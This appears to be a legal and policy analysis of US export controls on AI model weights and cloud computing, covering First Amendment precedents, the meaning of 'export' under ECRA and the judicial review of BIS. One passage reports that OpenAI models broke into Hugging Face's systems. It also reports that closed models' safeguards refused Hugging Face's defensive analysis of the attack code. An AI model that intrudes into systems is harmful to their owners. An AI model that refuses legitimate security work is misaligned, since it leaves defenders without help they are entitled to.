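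### The defense of open release, and the replies

In July 2026 Nvidia organized an open letter defending open weights. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed it after a few days of criticism but Anthropic did not. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick thought the restrictions it favored would remove most of what makes open models useful. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Uren cites an Axios source who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby the administration for a ban every three to five months.

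In July 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made the developers' case for open release. He argued that closed development would deny models to small companies and universities without keeping them from China, because Chinese spies could steal them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Developers can change their minds about open release, and one developer's good judgment does not bind other developers.

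Defenders also say that an American control would mostly benefit Chinese developers. A Just Security essay argues that governments, universities and startups will build on open models in any case, so shutting down American ones would send them to Chinese alternatives. An earlier essay on the same site called export controls on open models "porous and ineffective" and proposed choosing how to release each model according to its risks. The argument is strong for a model no better than the Chinese ones foreigners can already download, and weaker for a model well ahead of them. BIS could use that distinction, as it did in 2025 when it tied the threshold for closed models to the best published model.

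The argument that Chinese laboratories would take the market if the United States imposed a control would also be weaker if China limited exports of its own open models. Uren reports that the Chinese government was considering such limits, partly because the models were becoming more dangerous.

A more practical defense comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI models broke into its systems in July 2026, the company tried to analyze the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This is good evidence that defenders need models they control, but weaker evidence against every license requirement, because GLM 5.2 was already public and laboratories could give trusted security teams special access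 to closed models.

Some supporters want the government to protect open models by law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor for American open weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) would go further and abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, relying more on the companies that provide access to models. Those companies can cut off customers who use a hosted model, but not people who run a downloaded copy.

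A reply in Tech Policy Press accepts much of the defense. It calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says the industry campaign "overshot its mark", because developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That position does not require BIS to treat publication as an export, since a general safety law could require tests before the release of any powerful model, open or closed, and leave section 734.7 as it is.

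## Whether the First Amendment protects the release of weights

The First Amendment may bar BIS from requiring a license before a developer posts model weights, even if ECRA allows it. Much depends on whether posting weights counts as speech. The closest cases concern encryption programs, a tool for unlocking DVDs, and files for 3D-printing guns.

A prior restraint is an order or licensing requirement that stops people from speaking before a court has found the speech unlawful. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, which restrict speech because of what it says. The government must then show that the rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules, which restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its message. This test requires the government to show that the rule serves an important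 interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

A court applies these standards only if the First Amendment covers the activity. Judge Krause (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, insisted on this requirement for computer code. Her opinion makes it harder to rely on the older cases.

### The encryption cases

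In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a book on cryptography and a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book. The department allowed the book to be exported but required a license for the disk. A federal trial judge in Washington upheld that decision in 1996. He assumed that the code was speech, but found the rule content-neutral because the government was regulating the code for what it could do, not for any idea in it. He then upheld the rule under intermediate scrutiny. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without deciding the constitutional question, because the Commerce Department had taken over export controls on commercial encryption. The trial judge's reasoning in *Karn* is therefore useful to BIS, but it is not binding precedent.

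As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or his paper about it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the trial court held that both were speech and even extended its reasoning to compiled object code.

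A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein in 1999 on narrower grounds. It found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to one another, and it held that the export licensing scheme, by then run by Commerce, was an unlawful prior restraint. It expressed no opinion on object code. Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

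The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Those judges never ruled, because the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing became moot. Other courts still cite the withdrawn opinion, but even a laboratory in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, cannot rely on it as binding precedent.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, much as musicians use a score. It called for intermediate scrutiny of the export rules but sent the case back without deciding whether their license requirement was constitutional.

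The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected to *Junger*'s broadest language on the ground that everything is an expressive means of conveying information about itself. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make selling padlocks speech. Kerr's objection to that language seems right, and Krause adopted it in 2026.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted the source code and object code of a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, accepted that programmers can communicate through either kind of code. But it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an injunction against posting the program, because the law applied to the program's ability to instruct a computer, which the court did not consider speech. *Corley* is binding in that circuit and is probably the best appellate precedent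 for BIS, since a court could accept that weights have some expressive value and still uphold a control on what they do.

### The gun-file cases

Defense Distributed sued after the State Department demanded that it take down its files for a plastic pistol. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let the group repost the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that the files, once reposted, would stay online forever even if the group lost, but that the group could still publish them later if it won. Judge Jones dissented and would have treated the rule as a content-based prior restraint. The government settled in 2018, so the court never decided whether the files were speech.

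The majority's reasoning about permanent harm applies almost exactly to releasing weights. A laboratory that sued over a license denial would have to persuade a judge to allow an irreversible release before the case was decided, and might lose months even if it eventually won.

After the settlement, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, and the state legislature made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing guns to people who are not licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is protected expression.

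On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit rejected that argument. Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent." The person claiming protection has to show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Defense Distributed's complaint listed file types without explaining what each file did or conveyed. The group had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those facts, so it lost without a ruling on whether the gun files were speech.

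Krause listed the facts a court should consider. The table applies them to openly posted weights, with the answers each side would probably give.

| What a court would ask | The laboratory's answer | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of file is it? | Scientific data that records the result of training | Something closer to object code, since nobody reads it directly |
| How do people use it? | Researchers study it to learn how models work and to check published findings | Most people load it onto a machine and run the model |
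| Who communicates with whom? | One research group shares its work with others | A developer supplies instructions to a computer |
| What is its purpose? | To publish research and let people produce and read text | To perform tasks |
| What does it communicate? | What the model has learned, and the developer's choices about how it should respond | Nothing that a reader could state without running or analyzing the model |

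A laboratory could probably plead a better case than Defense Distributed did, because it could name the researchers who had downloaded its earlier models and the papers they had published. But Krause's comparison of code with aeronautical charts would weaken that case. Courts have denied First Amendment coverage to the charts, even though they convey information, because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. Many people use models in much the same way.

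Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code. That is true for a company in a circuit that had no precedent, but the ruling offers less protection than *Junger*.

The Supreme Court may resolve the difference. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with further signs of expressiveness. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the Court asked New Jersey for a response in September, after the state had waived its right to give one. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and the Court had not acted on the petition as of December 2. The petition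 also raises a dispute about which court should have heard the case, so the Court could take the case without deciding the question about code.

### What the TikTok ruling adds

In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the law raised a First Amendment issue. It treated the law as content-neutral because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, and applied intermediate scrutiny.

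The government did not have to prove that China had already misused the data. The justices gave substantial weight to the political branches' predictions about national security and relied on the public record, not the classified evidence the government had filed. BIS would cite the decision to defend a control based on what attackers might do with a model, even if no one had yet used it that way.

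But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. It was reviewing an act of Congress aimed at one company under a foreign adversary's control, whereas a BIS rule on weights would be an agency's decision to stop Americans from publishing their own work. The Court also upheld the law on the data-collection ground, without relying on the government's other concern, that China would manipulate what Americans saw. The case would therefore give less support to restricting weights because of the content of a model's output.

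### The argument that releasing weights is speech

The simplest argument for protection treats weights as a kind of code. In a 2024 public comment that Rozenshtein quotes, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned that courts might find First Amendment problems with export controls on published weights, and that such controls could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, writes that restrictions on access to AI models raise "the same constitutional and speech concerns" as the old encryption controls. The Abundance Institute argues in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models.

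The comparison between model weights and encryption code is weaker than its supporters suggest. The appeals panel in Bernstein relied on the fact that people could read Snuffle's source code, but people don't read the weights of a 70-billion-parameter language model to learn what its developer thinks.

A better argument is based on what the model produces. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on Americans' right to receive information, whatever its source, and on developers' right to make editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's decisions about which posts to show can be protected editorial judgment. Barthold argues that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. Paradis (2024) goes further, arguing that large language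 models have a claim to be pure speech, which would subject restrictions on them to strict scrutiny.

If courts accept that a model's outputs are protected speech, a ban on distributing its weights could also burden the people who would use the model to write and learn. A law against selling printing presses would similarly restrict speech, even though a press isn't itself speech. But this argument is stronger for a chatbot than for a model that controls a robot, and it doesn't show that people need their own copy of the weights when they can use a similar model online.

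*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, argues that a model's outputs are not protected speech, though rules on tools that help people speak or listen still get a weaker form of First Amendment scrutiny. On that view, a laboratory could still challenge a license requirement for weights but would be less likely to win.

The regulations exclude published material, which gives some support to the argument that the First Amendment protects the release of weights. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this exclusion as codifying First Amendment values. That may explain why the government wrote it, but an agency can protect more speech than the Constitution requires.

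### The argument that there is no general right

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions". He compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python programming can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell from the list of numbers what the model does. People can understand weights only by running the model or using sophisticated computational analysis. In *Securing the Weights* (2026), Trevino and Nikolich reach the same conclusion and classify the distribution of weights as conduct.

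Defenders of open release can reply that people also need instruments to understand much scientific data. Raw seismograph readings mean little to the eye, yet a ban on geologists publishing them would face a serious First Amendment challenge. Rozenshtein anticipates this reply and answers that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. That is right about most downloads, but it is less convincing when a research group publishes weights so that others can study the model's internals. For those users, the word "solely" is too strong.

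Rozenshtein allows exceptions. A ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is unreadable. He doubts this would often matter, since most users run models in the cloud. He also accepts that posting weights to protest AI regulation could be expressive, but thinks the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

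Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but concedes that the First Amendment has some bearing on distributing weights. It predicts that limits on weights will survive First Amendment challenges, often under intermediate scrutiny. This seems the most likely outcome for a well-drafted law, because a court could acknowledge the research value of weights without giving every model file the same protection as a pamphlet.

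### A license before posting

If BIS required a license to post the weights of any model that can break into a defended company network without human help, a California laboratory that wanted to release such a model would need a license to post it on any public download page. This is because BIS treats an upload as an export to every country.

If a court decides that the First Amendment does not cover the weights, it will apply neither strict nor intermediate scrutiny, and the laboratory will have to rely on its other legal arguments. If the court decides that the First Amendment does cover them, it will most likely apply intermediate scrutiny, because BIS can argue, as in *Corley*, that it is regulating what the file makes a computer do, regardless of the ideas it contains.

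A different capability test might lead to strict scrutiny. Suppose the license requirement applied to models that give a novice accurate instructions for making a pathogen. The danger would come from text that a person reads and understands, so the rule would look content-based. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a more demanding standard than intermediate scrutiny to a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, because the ban depended on what the speaker communicated. It still upheld the ban, deferring considerably to the government on national security. BIS might therefore be able to defend the pathogen rule, but it would need better evidence than for the hacking rule.

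Under intermediate scrutiny, BIS would have to show that releasing models above the threshold creates a real danger and that the license requirement would reduce it. BIS would probably have the most trouble comparing these models with those already online, since stopping the California release prevents little harm if attackers can download an equally capable Chinese model. BIS would also have to show that its test identifies dangerous models, because a model that solves a practice exercise may fail against a real company's defenses.

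The laboratory would point out that the rule also keeps the weights from Americans, who are not the target of export controls. BIS could answer that nobody can confine a public download to one country, and that intermediate scrutiny does not require it to choose the least restrictive rule. BIS would have a stronger case if the laboratory could still publish its paper, source code and test results, and give trusted researchers access to the model. A rule that also restricted the paper would be much harder to defend.

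Strict scrutiny would make it harder for BIS to justify rejecting those alternatives. If the laboratory proposed a 30-day notice rule instead, BIS would have to prove that notice would not work, perhaps because the model finds new weaknesses faster than software companies can fix them. The government's earlier statements in favor of open models would not prevent it from changing its position, but the laboratory would cite them to argue that the danger was not compelling.

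The laboratory would call the rule a prior restraint under either standard. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security. That precedent would strongly support the laboratory if model weights were like a newspaper article. BIS would answer that the rule is more like requiring a license to distribute a dangerous tool, so the dispute would again depend on whether the release is speech.

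### Deadlines and judicial review

A license requirement can be unconstitutional because of its procedure, even if the government has a good reason to require a license. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor either to license a film quickly or to go to court and prove that it was unprotected. Any restraint before the court ruled had to be brief, and the court had to decide promptly. Without such limits, officials can suppress a film by delaying their decision.

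The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules failed this test. Officials were supposed to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but there was no deadline for the president or for internal appeals. An applicant who lost could not ask a court to review the decision. The panel also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, because they could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy.

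The full *Freedman* procedure may not apply to the hacking rule. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system for park events did not need that procedure, but did need clear standards and effective judicial review. BIS would argue that its rule is also content-neutral. The laboratory would answer that a park permit regulates where and when people gather, while a license denial would keep the weights from the public altogether.

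BIS would improve its chances in court by building in the protections anyway, as Vagle recommends for any licensing of weights. A judge would then have definite limits to check. BIS could publish the test and the passing score, decide within 30 days, give written reasons and treat silence as approval. It could also limit the grounds for refusal to the hacking danger, so that officials could not block a model for its political answers.

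BIS would find it harder to provide court review by itself, because ECRA exempts its decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge agency decisions. A court could probably still hear a constitutional claim, but the *Bernstein* panel's objection would remain relevant unless a denied applicant had a quick and reliable way to get a ruling. Congress could provide one in a new licensing law. Speed matters for weights because other developers may release better models within months, so there may be little demand left for a model if the laboratory has to wait a year for a judgment.

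### Why renting servers raises the problem less

A license requirement for the Shanghai company's rental in Virginia would not stop anyone from publishing. The provider rents out machines, and the government can regulate most commercial services without meeting a First Amendment standard. The November 2026 rule is further removed from speech, because BIS requires the license for shipping chips or changing their use. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the Shanghai company could not claim a First Amendment right to train its model.

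An American provider could argue that customers use rented chips to produce speech, but people also use electricity and office space to produce speech. The argument would be stronger if BIS restricted only customers who trained models to express particular views.

Americans who lose access to a finished model could invoke the right to receive information that Barthold describes. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time after the June 2026 export directive, so it shut off the two models for all its customers worldwide. Americans therefore lost a source of information because of a rule about foreigners. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued over the directive but seems to have relied on other arguments. MLex's (2026) summary of the complaint lists claims under ECRA, the emergency powers statute and the law on agency procedure, but no First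 Amendment claim.

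## How courts would read the statute and review BIS

If BIS required a license for the Shanghai company's rental in Virginia, a legal challenge would depend mainly on what "export" means in ECRA. The provider would argue that renting out a chip that stays in its rack is not exporting it, and that is probably the better reading of the statute. But the provider might have trouble getting a court to apply that reading, because ECRA bars the usual kind of challenge to a federal rule, and in most of the suits that remain, judges ask only whether BIS has plainly exceeded its powers.

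### Whether remote use can be an export

ECRA's definition of "export" has two parts, one covering shipment or transmission and the other covering release or transfer. To cover rentals, BIS would have to show that they fit one of these parts or that the definition is not limited to them.

BIS could argue that the provider effectively transmits the chip, since the customer in Shanghai sends it instructions and gets back results as if the chip were there. The provider would answer that the definition concerns transmission "of the item", and that only data crosses the border. Some of that data, such as finished weights, may itself be an item, but requiring a license to download weights is different from requiring one to rent chips.

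The definition applies "release or transfer" only to technology and source code, although the phrase sounds closer to giving someone access. Congress provided that a person can export a design without sending it anywhere, but it did not extend that rule to machines. If it had, a university in Ohio would export its computing cluster whenever a visiting Chinese student ran a job on it.

BIS's best textual argument is that the word "includes" in ECRA's definition of "export" does not limit exports to the listed acts. When Congress passed ECRA in 2018, BIS's regulations already had a clause treating the transfer of control of a spacecraft as an export. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) wrote in a case brought by FedEx that Congress "statutorily endorsed those preexisting regulations". BIS could argue that Congress therefore accepted that an export can occur even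 when nothing moves.

The provider has two replies. First, courts usually expect an unlisted example to resemble the listed ones, and a temporary login resembles them even less than a change of satellite operator does. Second, in 2018 Congress preserved BIS's existing "determinations" and "other forms of administrative action", which arguably include the advisory opinions on cloud computing. But Congress preserved them only until BIS changed them, so the second reply does not show that BIS is bound by its old reading.

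### ECRA's purposes and general powers

BIS might instead rely on ECRA's purposes. According to Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, these include controlling "the release of items for use in" weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and military programs that pose a threat. Here "release" applies to every kind of item, so BIS could argue that a provider releases a chip for use in a military program when it lets a military contractor run jobs on the chip. A general clause in ECRA also lets Commerce take other action needed to carry out the statute.

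But the same passage on purposes also lists the acts to control: exports, reexports, in-country transfers and specific activities of US persons. The purposes explain why BIS controls those four things and do not let it control anything else. Similarly, if the general clause let BIS regulate any service that might help a foreign military, Congress would hardly have needed to list the US-person activities that BIS may control, or to lengthen that list in 2022.

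### Why the chip rule is on firmer ground

A Texas company that ships H100s to Malaysia is exporting them under any reading of the statute, so BIS needs none of these arguments in that case. ECRA also requires Commerce to keep a list of "foreign persons and end-uses" that it determines to be a threat, in a provision Moloney quotes. Congress therefore expected BIS to consider what happens to an item after it arrives.

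In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security named the uses of large-scale computing power it had in mind, including weapons development, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. A company could argue that an ordinary commercial chatbot doesn't belong on this list, but it would be asking a judge to overrule BIS on what endangers the country, which judges seldom do.

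A Malaysian operator might object that the United States is regulating a service that one foreign company provides to another. Courts try to read statutes consistently with international law, which limits a country's power over conduct abroad. But ECRA expressly covers foreign persons who reexport or transfer items under US jurisdiction, so the operator would have to overcome fairly clear text.

### Weak points in the November rule

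The duty to get a license after a change of customers is easier to challenge in court than the duty to get one before shipping. ECRA provides that an in-country transfer "means" a change in end use or end user, so BIS cannot add to the definition as it might if the statute used "includes".

Suppose the Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company that trains language models. A year later, it lets the Shanghai company use the same chips, also to train language models. The operator could argue that the use hasn't changed and that it is still the end user, because BIS's regulations define an end user as someone who "receives and ultimately uses" an item. The Shanghai company is not in Malaysia and does not receive the chips.

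BIS would stress "ultimately uses" and argue that the chips, at least, are running in Malaysia. It could also define the new end use as supplying computing power to a Chinese company. Both readings are plausible. BIS can often avoid the dispute for new shipments to Malaysia, because most now need a license anyway and it can add a condition about future customers to the license. It can't do this for chips that were shipped to Germany without a license.

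The rule's treatment of older rentals is open to another objection, because courts generally do not let an agency penalize past conduct under a new rule unless Congress clearly allowed it. The 90-day deadline for existing data centers mostly avoids this objection because it concerns service they provide from then on. BIS's position on earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", is more vulnerable to it.

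If BIS tried to fine an operator for a rental in 2024, the operator could raise a constitutional claim that it had no fair warning. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a Labor Department reading that would have made drug companies liable for a practice the department had long left alone. The comparison works well for an operator that rented out spare capacity, but less well for one that bought chips specifically to fill a Chinese company's order, because BIS did not say in its old cloud opinions that such a purchase was lawful.

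A challenger could also object that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced. In the provision Moloney quotes, Congress told Commerce to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but did not name Treasury. The challenger would argue that the rule reflects Treasury's judgment when Congress wanted Commerce's.

This argument is unlikely to succeed. ECRA gives the underlying power to the president, whose staff includes the council. It also allows Commerce to consult other agencies, and Commerce issued the rule in its own name. GAO describes Commerce as solely responsible for investigating violations and taking enforcement action, but that does not prevent other officials from drafting a regulation.

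### Independent judgment since *Loper Bright*

Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so BIS could have won the argument about "includes" by showing that the word was ambiguous. Moloney notes that federal courts cited the case more than 18,000 times. The Supreme Court overruled it on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves, although they may give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive.

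*Loper Bright* may not apply to BIS. The Court relied heavily on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them, and ECRA exempts BIS from that section. However, Beline (2025), in *Is Trade Special?*, reads the decision as also rejecting *Chevron* on constitutional grounds. If so, the exemption does not restore *Chevron* for export controls. ECRA itself does not require judges to accept BIS's interpretations of the statute.

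The government could also argue that the separation of powers requires courts to defer to BIS. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the government made this argument about Treasury in a sanctions case, telling the court that deference "flows from separation-of-powers principles", not from *Chevron*. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that the Supreme Court made no explicit exception for national security in *Loper Bright*. Donohue (2026) finds courts less willing to defer in areas that touch on national security, and Huang (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, argues that closer review of Treasury's sanctions office would not violate the separation of powers.

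In a case about rentals, a judge can accept BIS's view that a Chinese laboratory with 10,000 chips is dangerous and still decide independently whether renting is exporting. Moloney expects courts to uphold expansive BIS decisions about which foreign companies threaten national security, and Cremean expects them to uphold export-related agency decisions. Those predictions seem right for the November rule, where the hard judgments are about threats, but they are less helpful for a direct control on rentals, where the hard question is what "export" means.

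### The weight of BIS's old position

A judge looking for the best reading would also consider BIS's past views. In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that an agency's view can be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it. BIS held for more than fifteen years that providing computing power is not an export, and that consistency favors the provider.

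Timing helps the provider less, because the cloud opinions are older than ECRA. The provider could argue that Congress knew of them in 2018 and chose similar wording for that reason. This is possible, but ECRA does not mention cloud computing, and a few letters to companies are weak evidence of what Congress intended.

When most agencies reverse a position, a court can require them to acknowledge and explain the change. That requirement comes from the APA, so the provider could not ordinarily use it against BIS. The November rule is also less of a reversal than a direct control on rentals would be, because it only narrows the earlier position.

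### Major questions and national security

The provider would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a new power of great economic and political importance. Judges are more suspicious when the agency has never used the power before or when Congress has considered granting it but has not.

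A license requirement for cloud services fits that description well because the industry is large, it has relied on BIS's old position, and bills on remote access have been before Congress since at least 2024. The November rule changed the conditions on which a company can ship a chip. That is a large change for the industry, but the rule fits the description badly because governments have licensed exports of powerful computers for decades.

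It is uncertain whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it in that field, where Congress usually means to give the president wide discretion. In February 2026 the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, does not authorize tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine despite the tariffs' connection to foreign affairs. The other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation, so neither view of the doctrine had a majority.

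BIS could distinguish the tariff case because it concerned the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress, while ECRA exists to restrict exports. But the decision is still a risk for BIS, because six justices declined to read a broadly worded statute as granting a power it did not mention, and the provider would ask the court to read "export" just as narrowly.

### What ECRA leaves for the courts

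The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) cites the APA as an example of a statute that authorizes courts to review agencies. Under the APA, a company can ask a court to set aside a rule because the agency misread the law, reasoned badly or skipped public comment. Section 4821 of ECRA, printed in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, removes most of this recourse by exempting work under ECRA from the APA's main provisions on rulemaking and court review, with narrow exceptions that include civil penalties.

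BIS could therefore put the November rule into effect before taking public comment. The section instead gives Congress a checking role. The president must notify one committee in each house of any proposed change to the EAR in advance and explain the reasons for it.

The bar on judicial review predates ECRA. In *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, Cordell traced the export control system to Second World War controls that people expected to be temporary, and asked whether it was time to let exporters challenge decisions in court. Donohue finds that courts have narrowed a separate APA exemption for "foreign affairs" functions, but this does little for exporters because ECRA's exemption doesn't depend on that one. Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) quotes a former official who made much the same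 point when the State Department tried to widen the foreign affairs exemption in March 2025.

A company still has a few ways to get its argument before a judge:

| Route | What the company argues | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Suit over statutory power | BIS plainly did something ECRA does not allow | An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough |
| Constitutional suit | BIS gave no fair warning, for example, or restricted speech | A foreign company with no presence in the United States may have no such rights |
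| Defense against a civil penalty | The conduct did not need a license | The company has to risk the penalty first |
| Defense in a criminal case | The conduct did not need a license, or the violation was not willful | Individuals can face prison |

FedEx tried the first two routes in 2019. It complained that BIS held carriers responsible for illegal exports inside packages they could not realistically inspect. Cloud providers could make a similar complaint. A federal trial court dismissed the suit in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). The appeals court affirmed, finding no error extreme enough to put BIS outside its powers.

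A Chinese company was also unsuccessful in the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). The company, a spinning mill in Xinjiang, challenged its place on the Entity List under ECRA, the APA and the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The court refused to suspend the listing while the case continued. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared suits of this type to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football that rarely works.

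A judge could therefore think BIS's reading of "export" was wrong and still rule against the provider in Virginia, because the word "includes" means the error is not plain. The provider would have a better chance if BIS relied only on ECRA's purposes, since BIS could not then point to a listed act.

A penalty case gives the provider more room to argue about the best reading of the statute. BIS must offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, and a company that loses can seek review in court. Miller & Chevalier suggests that *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) may limit such proceedings. The Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud were entitled to a jury when the government sought civil penalties. But the Court relied on the resemblance to common-law fraud suits, and export violations have no equally obvious counterpart.

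### Why few exporters sue

Companies usually settle with BIS. The agency's *News and Updates* page reports that Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over illegal shipments to China, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed. The German company Bosch disclosed its own violations and agreed in June to pay about $36 million, half the value of its shipments. Penalties this large give a company good reason to cooperate even if it thinks BIS has misread the law.

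Exporters have reason not to sue BIS because they need its approval for their next sale, and they ordinarily cannot challenge a license denial in court. A cloud provider can avoid a dispute even more easily than a manufacturer, because it can close one customer's account and rent the chips to another. As a result, courts rarely review BIS's interpretations.

No lawsuit against the November 2026 rule was publicly known by early December, probably because neither the comment period nor the grace period for existing data centers had ended. A likely plaintiff would be an operator that is refused a license and then loses its supply of chips, though a foreign operator might be unable to bring constitutional claims. Legion LegalTech's ECRA claim over the restrictions on Anthropic's models could produce a relevant ruling sooner, unless the court finds the claim moot because Commerce has lifted the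 restrictions.

### What the pending bills imply

Cloud companies can cite the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that BIS lacks power over rentals. They can argue that members of Congress would not spend years trying to grant a power BIS already had, and one of the bill's sponsors has said outright that BIS does not have it. Both versions of the bill also list remote access separately from exports, which suggests that the two are different. In a major questions case, a judge might also count the failure of earlier bills against BIS.

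BIS would answer that Congress often legislates to remove doubt. Baker McKenzie writes that the House bill would "expressly expand" BIS's authority, and Latham & Watkins refers to what "many perceive to be a gap". Both descriptions are consistent with BIS already having some untested authority. The Supreme Court has repeatedly warned against using a later Congress's views to interpret an earlier statute. A bill can fail because members think it unnecessary, because they dislike it, or because they run out of time.

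BIS has the stronger side of this argument unless the bills are enacted. Senators' views in 2025 are weak evidence of what Congress meant by "export" in 2018, and the wording of ECRA is much better evidence. But if Congress enacted a law that defined remote access as a separate activity and limited BIS's power over it, a judge would be reluctant to let BIS avoid those limits by calling the same activity an export. The annual defense bill could have this effect if its remote access provision covers only data centers abroad, because the provider in Virginia could argue that Congress had considered rentals and left American servers out. Congress could prevent that inference by adding a sentence that preserves whatever authority BIS already has.

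## What the evidence shows about closing either channel

Chinese companies rent a large amount of American computing power, but nobody has published a measured total. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. Analysts use this unit, the computing power of one H100 chip, to add up chips of different speeds. King writes that if cloud providers track how much they rent to Chinese customers, they do not share the number with the public or, as far as King knows, with the government.

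### How the estimates work

King's upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the research group Epoch AI counts as sold or deployed by chip companies from 2022 to 2025. King subtracts chips sold to China and to companies that offer no cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting chips in data centers set aside for American frontier laboratories leaves about 11 million, and sorting through the remaining buyers reduces the figure to about 9 million. That is the world's entire rental market, so Chinese companies could rent that much only if nobody else rented anything.

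The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported. It omits unreported deals but may include chips that a provider has promised and not yet installed, so it is not a true minimum. King also cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk, which produced an estimate of about 1 million.

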